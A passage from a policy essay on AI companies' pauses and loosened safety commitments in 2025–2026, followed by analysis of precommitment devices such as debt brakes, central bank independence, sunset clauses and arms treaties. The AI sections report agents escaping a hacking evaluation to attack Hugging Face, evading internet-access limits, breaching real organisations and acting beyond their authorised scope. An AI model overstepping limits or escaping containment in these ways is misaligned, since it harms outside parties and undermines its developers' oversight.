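Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods of assessing risk were falling behind. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever triggering an alarm.

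Gan's race model gives Kaplan's argument some support, because in it one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But restraint is more likely to slow rivals if they believe it will last, and few will believe a commitment that lapses whenever the company is not ahead. Such a commitment also lapses in a close race, which is often when the temptation to skip a safeguard is strongest.

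### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for models whose ability to do harm is "High" or "Critical". The company said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The framework allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the other developer has done and judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

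This is fairly careful for an escape clause, and many emergency laws have vaguer triggers. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The required minimum also depends on the least careful developer with a comparable model. If that developer has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI judges that weakening its own would hardly change the overall risk, it could weaken them a great deal as long as they stayed stronger than the other developer's. This is close to the outcome Anthropic feared, in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

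### Pauses after incidents

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) linked the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software.

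In late July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused almost all other training and testing of its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the pause to unauthorised internet access. The Associated Press instead connected it with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to the behaviour of its own AI.

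A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model had not harmed anyone outside the company, so the gate worked roughly as intended. The fault would matter a great deal to a ministry, because an AI that needs approval for each plan but sometimes acts without it is using more authority than it was given.

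OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited somewhere between a few days and two months longer for a new model.

### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how carefully people build it. He still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but thinks companies should now slow down enough to do the work safely.

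The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei warned that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

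Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment and security work can continue during that time. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The large handoff of trust in *AI 2027* happens at this step, so the wait applies to one of the most important decisions a developer controls.

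Fourteen days is short, however. With λ at 0.1 a month, as in the earlier examples, a two-week trial would expose about 5 percent of unfit models. To expose half of them, the tests would have to be about fifteen times as revealing, with a λ of about 1.5. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors, which would expose 18 to 26 percent at the original λ. Two weeks may still be enough to find an obvious fault, and it gives the company a chance to learn how such a rule works in practice.

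A longer wait would be hard to fit into the current pace of releases. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, 48 days later. With a 90-day wait, the two later models would have been on sale before Anthropic could use Opus 5.5 to help build their successors.

The post also points out that outsiders never saw the original date for pre-training and will not see the new one. Anthropic decides when the model is secure enough to begin, and where safety research ends and capability research starts. The post accepts that the company did delay something, because Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting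 the clock when a developer files a digital fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor, which would at least let somebody else check the dates.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which developers could raise as safeguards and human abilities improve. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before building a more powerful system, and the first threshold would concern whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. This resembles a staged handover, although passing each threshold would permit more capability rather than more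 authority.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how a model would use authority.

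Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and gave this as a reason for common standards. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI argued that technical work inside individual laboratories would not be enough, and that developers need shared standards on when to slow down or stop. So each company had now said publicly that it could not be relied on to stay cautious for very long on its own.

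### Incidents and competition

The record suggests that incidents caused by AI lengthened stages, while competition loosened the written rules.

| When | What changed | Effect | Main reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's policy | Looser rule | A rival might go ahead without safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework | Looser rule | A rival might release without safeguards |
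| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy | Looser rule | Rivals would not pause |
| February to June 2026 | Release of Anthropic's model Mythos | Longer wait | The model's skill at hacking |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's training | Longer wait | An attack by its agents |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's training | Longer wait | An agent evaded its internet limits |
| September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Bad results in internal tests |
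| November 2026 | Anthropic's pre-training | Longer wait | Security and alignment work |

The table lists selected well-known cases from only two companies, and two of its rows do not fit the pattern well. Anthropic held back Mythos mainly because of what it could do, and Amodei wrote that the November delay was not a response to any security incident. Companies may instead have slowed down when they had a specific problem with a specific model. An incident is the most persuasive kind of problem, but a bad test result or an alarming skill can be enough to cause a delay.

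The weakening of Anthropic's security standard in May 2025 is also hard to classify, because it counts as an effect of competition only if the hurry to release Opus 4 was itself caused by competition. Incidents can change written rules as well as schedules. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

The difference may arise because an incident draws attention to the harm from going ahead, while a rival draws attention to the harm from waiting. In the waiting formula, the July attack gave OpenAI direct evidence that p was higher than it had hoped. A competitor's progress raised w without providing any evidence about p. Companies responded to the evidence much as they should under the formula, at least for a few weeks. This is the reverse of what happened at NASA, where deviance was normalised, though a few months are too short to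 show that AI companies will avoid normalising it.

The two effects also last for different lengths of time. OpenAI's August pause ended after two weeks, but Anthropic has not restored the general commitment it dropped in February. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents his company's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. By December 2026 Anthropic was therefore in some ways behaving more cautiously than in 2023 while promising less. A government that relied on its supplier's caution would be relying on something that weakens as memories of recent incidents fade.

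### Regulation, the stock market and reputation

Anthropic might have slowed down because it expected new laws. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, and that their leaders had joined calls for AI legislation. A company that expects rules has a reason to help write them and to show that it already follows something similar. This could explain why Amodei published his essay when he did. It explains OpenAI's pauses less well, because they came before the election, when Donald Trump was dismissing calls for regulation.

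Regulation may also have encouraged companies to promise less. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state is still deciding how to apply the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to matter well beyond California. Once a promise is legally enforceable, a careful lawyer will want it to be vague, and Anthropic removed its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. But Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with SB 53, as Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. It therefore had less legal reason to weaken its main policy, and its published reasons were mostly about rivals and the difficulty of the safeguards.

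Anthropic's stock market listing is a more obvious possible explanation. The company went public on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, and raised $81.3 billion according to UA.News. Two months earlier, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out that the man calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that also held back competitors would help protect his company's position. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but the company was also being added to a stock index that day, which forces some funds to buy.

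The dates suggest that this is not the full explanation. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October as a risk to its revenue. Amodei had also been asking for mandatory testing since at least June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The listing could easily have influenced how and when he presented the delay to the public. It probably had less influence on the delay itself, and it cannot explain what OpenAI did in August and September.

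Reputation is harder to rule out. Amodei describes it as part of his strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. If this works as well as he thinks, attracting staff makes up for some of the disadvantage of being cautious. But Anthropic dropped a famous promise in February even though doing so hurt its reputation. Reputation also depends partly on public incidents. OpenAI's agents had embarrassed it in public, and outsiders can't tell how long it would have paused if only its own staff had known about the attack.

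Anthropic's lead over its rivals may explain its delay better than any of these. Under version 3.0, the company promises to delay only when it is ahead, and by late 2026 many observers thought it was. A company that is a few months ahead can delay for six weeks and still lead. If that is why Anthropic delayed, the delay shows that competition leaves the leader room to pause, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a rival a week behind. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence that incidents matter, since OpenAI stopped while Anthropic was ahead of it on some widely used rankings.

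Pausing after an incident is a fairly easy test of a company. A factory stops a machine that has injured someone whether or not it has a written safety policy, because the next injury could be ruinous. Waiting is a harder test when a model has done nothing wrong yet, the safeguards are late, and a competitor is about to release something similar. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of a company waiting under those conditions.

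### The White House accord and the case for law

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Amodei welcomed the accord but did not think such agreements were enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments can endanger the public. As a hypothetical example, if each of the six signatories independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping its word through a difficult year, the chance that all six would do so would be only about 53 percent. In practice the decisions are probably linked,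 because one company's withdrawal would give the others a reason to follow. The accord also does nothing about developers that never signed it.

Amodei therefore argues that only law can make all developers comply. In addition to the waiting period, he wants developers to assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers to examine it. Regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do. The law would bar developers from passing certain capability levels until their safeguards had improved to match. States could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had complied.

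His argument fits the written policies. OpenAI's clause and the two changes that loosened Anthropic's pause commitment all depended on what a rival might do, and a law that bound every rival would remove that excuse. But a national law binds only companies within its jurisdiction, which is why Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. A law can also be weak. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so the law's effect depends heavily on what the developer commits to in that framework.

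Critics disagree about whether Amodei's proposals are too self-interested or too mild. UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at the frontier, which weakens the charge for small firms but not for a large rival trying to catch up. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, considers the proposals too mild.

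Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that its tests and reports would have much effect. He thinks a company could easily satisfy the letter of a reporting rule, and the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have already let in lack the full access that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. His doubts apply to law as much as to voluntary promises. Amodei compares the compulsory rules he wants with those for aircraft and drugs, but regulators approved both the Boeing 737 MAX and the drug aducanumab without the evidence that their own compulsory processes were supposed to provide.

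## How well binding rules have survived crises

Amodei wants laws because a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever a rival gets too close. Similarly, a parliament that writes a four-stage schedule into a statute this year can amend it next year, perhaps with the votes of some members who wrote it. Governments have long had this problem with debt, money, police powers and weapons. One answer is precommitment, an arrangement that makes a later change of course impossible or difficult.

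### Why people drop a plan they still agree with

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) described how a government that does what is best at each moment can end up with a worse result than one that follows a rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It arises even if the government's goals never change and no unforeseen event, such as a drought, gives it a good reason to change its schedule. Until 1977, as Fischer (1988) explains, the general case for rules looked weak, because a government free to choose could always choose whatever a good rule would have required.

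Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there. But once people have built them, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for dams it never wanted. The government can't prevent this by announcing that it won't build dams, because nobody would believe it, but a law against building on the plain would work.

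Something similar could happen in the invented country. Suppose everyone expects a drought within a few years. If the energy ministry spent 20 on training enough officials to approve the AI's plans quickly, the country could keep the system at stage 2 through the drought without further loss. Without those officials, the country would lose 80 from blackouts and late deliveries by staying at stage 2, compared with an expected loss of 50 under a waiver. Parliament would then be right to grant the waiver. But a ministry that foresees the waiver has little reason to train anyone, so the country faces an expected loss of 50 when it could have lost only 20.

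Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal level only when prices rise faster than people expected. Suppose the normal level is 6 percent, each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point, and the government wants to keep this total as low as possible:

4 × unemployment + inflation²

If people believe the government's promise of zero inflation and the government keeps it, the total is 24. But once people have agreed their wages, the government can do better by letting prices rise 2 percent, which lowers unemployment to 4 percent and the total to 20. People soon learn to expect this and ask for higher wages, so unemployment returns to 6 percent, inflation stays at 2 percent, and the total rises to 28. Going back to zero inflation then would push unemployment to 8 percent and the total to 32, so the government keeps inflation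 at 2 percent.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in this example takes the whole future into account, and that the problem comes from decisions already made. A parliament that votes on a waiver during the drought can no longer affect whether the ministry trained its staff, so it has no reason to consider how the prospect of a waiver influenced that decision. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even without a conflict of interest, in a society whose households are all identical. According to the background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, it affects many kinds of policy decision.

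### Who binds whom

In the Greek story, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Many writers have treated constitutions as a similar way of binding oneself in advance. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) opens its chapter on constitutions with a passage in which Spinoza compares Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to disregard even a royal command if it breaks the law.

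Ulysses expects to drop his plan because he will lose his judgement for an hour. Kydland and Prescott's model leaves out this reason, since its government stays calm throughout. A cabinet on the night of an earthquake could face the problem in the model, the one Ulysses expects, or both.

The social theorist Elster once cited independent central banks and regular elections as ways democracies bind themselves, but he criticises this view in *Ulises revisitado*. He writes that no electorate ever chose to give up the power to dismiss its representatives at will, and that politicians' motives probably explain regular elections better. He quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this goes too far but is closer to the truth than the idea of self-binding.

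The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from moving troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The assembly that wrote this rule had felt threatened by royal troops in 1789, and the king had no say in it. Elster also imagines an assembly in which 51 percent favour strong property rights but expect to become a minority. This majority can require a two-thirds vote for any later change, which binds their opponents far more than themselves.

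He does accept some cases as real self-binding. In 1989 and 1990 Hungary's parliament created a constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws. The court kept most of its power until 2010, when one party won two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution.

Ulysses also had a crew that would not obey him when he begged to be untied. Elster argues that a society has nothing outside itself to keep it bound, except international bodies with real power over it, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Constitutions therefore usually make change difficult but not impossible, and people can always act outside them. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and feared that binding the French too tightly would only enrage them.

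A party that expects to lose the next election might pass a strict schedule for handing authority to AI mainly to restrain its successors. The schedule could still do good whatever the party's motive, but the government that has to keep to it during a crisis such as a drought may never have wanted it.

### What overriding a rule should cost

An unbreakable rule is dangerous in a disaster its drafters didn't foresee, but a rule that anyone can break has little effect on what people expect. The economist Susanne Lohmann modelled this tradeoff between credibility and flexibility in 1992. In her model, a government worried about its own temptation to inflate appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule the banker, but doing so carries a fixed penalty. In ordinary times, the penalty outweighs the benefit of overruling, so the banker decides freely.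 In an extreme shock, overruling would be justified despite the penalty, so policy moves towards what the government wants.

The idea also applies to a stage that a minister can skip by accepting a penalty. Suppose a country has on average five mild droughts and two severe ones every ten years, and a war in one decade out of five. Skipping the stage saves 10 units in a mild drought, 30 in a severe one and 300 in a war. Each skip also does 50 units of harm that the minister overlooks, perhaps by leading officials and suppliers to expect another waiver.

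| Cost of overriding the rule | When the minister skips the stage | Average gain or loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In every drought and every war | Loss of 190 |
| 100 | Only in a war | Gain of 30 |
| 400 | Never | 0 |

With no penalty for skipping the stage, the minister skips it too often. With a penalty of 400, she never skips it, even in a war when she should. Any penalty between 30 and 300 leads her to the right decision every time, so the rule's writers don't need to know the exact ideal figure. A penalty of 40 would be better than 100 because the country loses less when the minister incurs it, but it leaves little margin if the writers misjudge how much a severe drought will tempt her.

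The Bank of England worked under a rule of roughly this kind in the nineteenth century. An act of 1844 limited the banknotes it could issue without gold to back them. During the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government promised to protect the Bank from legal consequences if it broke the limit. The Bank broke it only in 1857, because in the other two panics the promise alone calmed people. The limit came back into force each time.

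When a rule is very hard to abandon, its eventual failure can be worse. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, found that policymakers avoid strong commitments largely because breaking them would do the policymakers more harm. In 1991 Argentina made such a commitment by fixing the peso at one US dollar by law. Inflation fell sharply, and people trusted the rule enough to sign contracts and take out loans in dollars. By the late 1990s the exchange rate was badly hurting exporters, but giving it up would have ruined many borrowers, so the government held on until January 2002. The economy shrank by about 11 percent that year.

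In Lohmann's model, the government never overrules the central banker, because the banker knows when it would and concedes just enough to prevent it. Outsiders would see a central bank that had never lost a dispute. Similarly, a board would look independent even if it promoted an AI because it expected parliament to overrule a refusal.

Governments also break rules less predictably than this. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, assume that policymakers are tempted to abandon good plans and give in with a constant probability. At 5 percent a year, a three-year schedule would have an 86 percent chance of surviving to the end, and at 20 percent a year, a 51 percent chance. The probability is unlikely to stay constant in a war, but the arithmetic shows that a short schedule can survive even when commitment is fairly weak.

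### Deficit limits in Europe

European Union (EU) rules require member states to keep budget deficits below 3 percent of national income and public debt below 60 percent. Germany pushed for these limits to be enforceable in the 1990s, mostly because it worried about other countries, which makes the case a strong example of Seip's claim that people in politics try to bind others, not themselves. By 2003 Germany and France were both over the deficit limit, and the other finance ministers suspended the proceedings against them. Governments loosened the rules two years later.

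The EU's budget rules gained a general escape clause in 2011, which allows countries to exceed the normal limits in a severe downturn. In March 2020 the European Commission proposed using it for the first time, and finance ministers agreed three days later. Governments extended the suspension when Russia invaded Ukraine, and it lasted through 2023. The limits returned in revised form in April 2024, and that July the EU opened proceedings against seven countries for excessive deficits. A year later it let fifteen countries exceed the limits again for four years to spend more on defence.

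Germany has its own, stricter rule, the debt brake, which has been in its constitution since 2009. It limits the federal government's borrowing to 0.35 percent of national income a year, adjusted for booms and recessions. In an emergency beyond the state's control, a majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend the limit but must adopt a plan for repaying the extra debt. The Bundestag suspended the limit for 2020, 2021 and 2022.

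The government then moved €60 billion of borrowing, approved for the pandemic but not needed, to a climate fund for later years. The opposition Christian Democrats sued. On 15 November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck the transfer down, partly because the government had not adequately explained how the spending related to the pandemic. The government had to suspend the debt brake again for 2023, after most of the year had passed, and a year later the coalition collapsed in a quarrel over the budget.

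Friedrich Merz, who led the Christian Democrats in that lawsuit, won the election of February 2025 after defending the debt brake. On 4 March, with American support for Ukraine in doubt, he and his likely coalition partners announced that they would change it. Defence spending above 1 percent of national income would no longer count towards the limit, and a separate fund could borrow €500 billion for infrastructure. The changes required a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Smaller parties would have had enough seats to block them in the new Bundestag, so the outgoing one passed them. The upper house agreed on 21 March, 17 days after the announcement.

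The pandemic led to temporary suspensions of Germany's debt brake, while the military threat from Russia led to a permanent exemption. This fits the idea that crises mostly produce waivers and rivalries mostly produce new rules, though the exemption may also reflect ten years of complaints about bad roads and railways.

Switzerland's debt brake, which 85 percent of voters approved in 2001, has held up better. Parliament can authorise extraordinary spending by a majority of all members in each chamber, but it must then make up the difference, normally within six years. Switzerland borrowed heavily under this provision during the pandemic and kept the rule, though parliament gave itself until 2035 to make up that debt.

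According to the IMF, about nine in ten countries with a deficit limit exceeded it in 2020. That was probably right in many cases, and many of the rules had escape clauses for crises. It is more worrying that EU countries have met the EU's various fiscal rules only a little over half the time since the late 1990s, a period that includes many years without a crisis.

A broken rule can still have some effect, because a government that exceeds a limit by one point might otherwise have exceeded it by three. Friedrich Heinemann and colleagues reviewed 30 studies in 2018 and found that countries with fiscal rules generally ran smaller deficits. The evidence was weaker in studies that accounted for the possibility that thrifty countries are more likely to adopt such rules.

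### Central banks under pressure

Most rich countries deal with the temptation to inflate by delegating interest rates to a central bank whose leaders have fixed terms and don't face elections. In the decades before 1990, rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. But in 1992, Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found little relation between legal independence and inflation in developing countries. Inflation was higher where governments replaced the bank's governor often, regardless of the legal length of the term.

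In 1942 the Federal Reserve set aside its independence and agreed to hold down interest rates on government debt so that the United States could pay for World War II cheaply. It regained control of rates only through an agreement with the Treasury in 1951, almost six years after the war ended.

Turkey shows what happens when a president ignores the purpose of the law. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the last of them two days after a large rate rise, and the currency fell by as much as 15 percent when trading resumed. The next governor cut rates while prices were rising, and official inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022. After the 2023 election, Erdoğan appointed a more conventional team, which eventually raised the main rate to 50 percent.

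In the United States, Donald Trump pressed the Federal Reserve for lower rates throughout 2025. In August he announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. No president had ever dismissed a Fed governor. The Supreme Court let her stay in her post until it could hear the case, which it did in January 2026. That month the chairman, Jerome Powell, revealed that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about building repairs. He called this a pretext for pressure on interest rates.

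Political pressure on central banks is fairly common. Carola Binder examined reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and found that about a tenth of them faced it in an average year, including some with strong legal protection. The pressure was nearly always for lower interest rates. Cases where a governor gives way before anyone asks, as the central banker in Lohmann's model does, are hard to count.

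### Expiry dates and rising majorities

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The best-known recent example comes from the Patriot Act, which expanded American surveillance powers six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, recounts that Republicans in the House of Representatives insisted on an expiry date for many of the act's more controversial provisions, over vehement objections from the president's negotiators. When the date came at the end of 2005, Congress extended the provisions several times while it bargained. It then made most of them permanent with slight changes and set two to expire in 2009.

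Congress kept renewing those two provisions for another decade. In 2015 it renewed them only after banning the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which a leak had exposed two years earlier. In March 2020 the House and Senate could not agree on terms, and both provisions lapsed. So the expiry dates had some effect, but mostly after somebody revealed how the government had been using its powers.

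Britain's experience was more encouraging. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government wanted to hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge. The House of Commons refused and instead raised the limit from 14 days to 28, an extension that Parliament had to renew every year. In January 2011 a new government let the extension lapse, and the limit returned to 14 days.

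A sunset clause helps the side that wants a measure to lapse, because the other side has to find the votes to renew it. If a waiver for an AI expires, that burden falls on the minister who wants to continue it, but if the whole schedule expires, it falls on the schedule's supporters. The American ban on assault weapons expired this way in 2004.

Legislatures often renew a power by a comfortable majority, as France's parliament did with its state of emergency. Bruce Ackerman's proposal for an "emergency constitution", published in 2004, tries to make this progressively harder. The executive could act alone for a week, or two at most if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. After that, each further two months would need a larger share of the vote:

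| Extension | Share of the legislature required |
|---|---|
| First | More than 50% |
| Second | 60% |
| Third | 70% |
| Fourth and later | 80% |

Ackerman thinks this would work partly because it gives cautious legislators political cover. They can vote for the emergency twice, when their votes would make no difference, and oppose it later. A president who knows he will soon need opposition votes also has a reason to use his powers with restraint. But he has a stronger reason to hide abuses, so Ackerman would give the opposition most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and immediate access to all documents. A government could not return to a 50 percent threshold by declaring a new emergency, because the threshold would come down only gradually.

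No country has tried Ackerman's whole scheme. France's votes suggest that it would end a state of emergency in a quiet month but not after another attack. The National Assembly extended the country's state of emergency by 46 votes to 20 in May 2016, and by 489 to 26 in July, just after the killings in Nice. Ackerman accepts that repeated devastating attacks could keep the majorities for extension high.

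Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticise the whole idea of setting the ordinary constitution aside in emergencies. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that if panic makes politicians hand over too much power, as Ackerman argues, the same politicians are unlikely to adopt the strict limits he proposes or to respect them.

Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, extend this objection to legal limits in general. They argue that in a serious crisis, the public demands quick action and legislators know that they are badly informed, so they have "no real choice but to hand the reins to the executive", and that judges mostly keep quiet until the fear has passed. The paper's examples are the response to the 2001 attacks and the financial crisis of 2008. In September 2008 the House rejected a plan to let the Treasury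 spend $700 billion on bad mortgage assets. The stock market plunged, and within days Congress passed a version that gave the Treasury even more power.

If they are right, a schedule for handing authority to an AI would fail when it mattered most. But their own evidence is more mixed than their conclusion suggests. Vermeule studied the Patriot Act and two other anti-terrorism laws and found that governments got much less than they asked for each time. Three days after the 2001 attacks, Congress authorised force only against those responsible and anyone who harboured them, and refused to extend it to any future "terrorism or aggression". The Patriot Act let the government hold foreign suspects for seven days, although the administration had wanted to hold them indefinitely.

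Posner and Vermeule explain such differences by politics, especially the president's popularity and credibility. This view is hard to test because politics can explain both a legislature that gives way and one that resists. Mortenson disputes their later book in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, arguing that legal limits do constrain presidents. Law and politics may also be less separate than either side suggests. Germany's government lost its €60 billion because a court could enforce a constitutional rule and the opposition wanted it to. In Lohmann's terms, a legal limit is one of the things that make overriding politically damaging. Posner and Vermeule's account is more convincing for the first days of a crisis than for what happens six months later.

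### Leaving a treaty

A treaty comes closer to Elster's idea of a constraint enforced from outside, since another government can object if a country breaks it. But nearly all arms control treaties allow a party to leave. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, with inspectors watching. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

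In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the Trump administration gave six months' notice that it would withdraw, complaining also that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of this type. Neither side made much use of the six months to save the treaty. It ended on 2 August, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by a promise not to deploy such missiles first.

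Under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, a country must give six months' notice to withdraw, and if it is at war when the six months are up, it stays bound until the war ends. Because such a clause makes leaving in an emergency nearly impossible, it gives countries a reason to leave before one. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice while they were still at peace, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted to be free to use mines if it came. Ukraine, which was already at war and couldn't withdraw, announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for that.

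Withdrawal is still unusual. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from some 5,400 multilateral agreements, many with dozens of members. But countries tend to sign treaties they already intend to keep, and most treaties cover matters such as postal services, which countries have little reason to abandon in a war. The withdrawal rate for arms control treaties is probably a better guide to an AI schedule, and it seems to have been much higher since 2001. Besides the INF Treaty, the United States has left a treaty limiting missile defences and one allowing observation flights. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

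### How the devices compare

| Device | Who can undo it | How fast | What it costs them | Whether outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU deficit rules | Finance ministers, after a proposal from the Commission | 3 days in 2020 | Very little | Yes, but lenient enforcement is harder to spot |
| German debt brake, suspension | A majority of all Bundestag members | Days | A repayment plan and the risk of losing in court | Yes |
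| German debt brake, amendment | Two-thirds of both chambers | 17 days in 2025 | Concessions to other parties | Yes |
| Independent central bank | A leader who can dismiss or frighten the governor | Overnight in Turkey | A weaker currency and higher inflation | Dismissals are obvious, quiet concessions are not |
| Sunset clause | A simple majority at each expiry | Days | A public vote | Yes, though few people may notice |
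| Rising majorities | A share of the legislature that grows to 80% | Untested | Support from more and more opponents | Yes |
| Arms treaty | Any one party | Usually 6 months | Freeing its rivals too | Withdrawal is public, cheating is secret |

The requirement for a large majority did surprisingly little to slow Germany down. Some constitutions require a delay instead of a large majority, or as well as one. According to Elster, Norway requires one parliament to propose an amendment and a later one to adopt it, while Sweden requires two successive parliaments to approve it. Voters in both countries therefore get a say between the two steps. By contrast, Germany's old parliament passed Merz's amendment after voters had already elected a new one.

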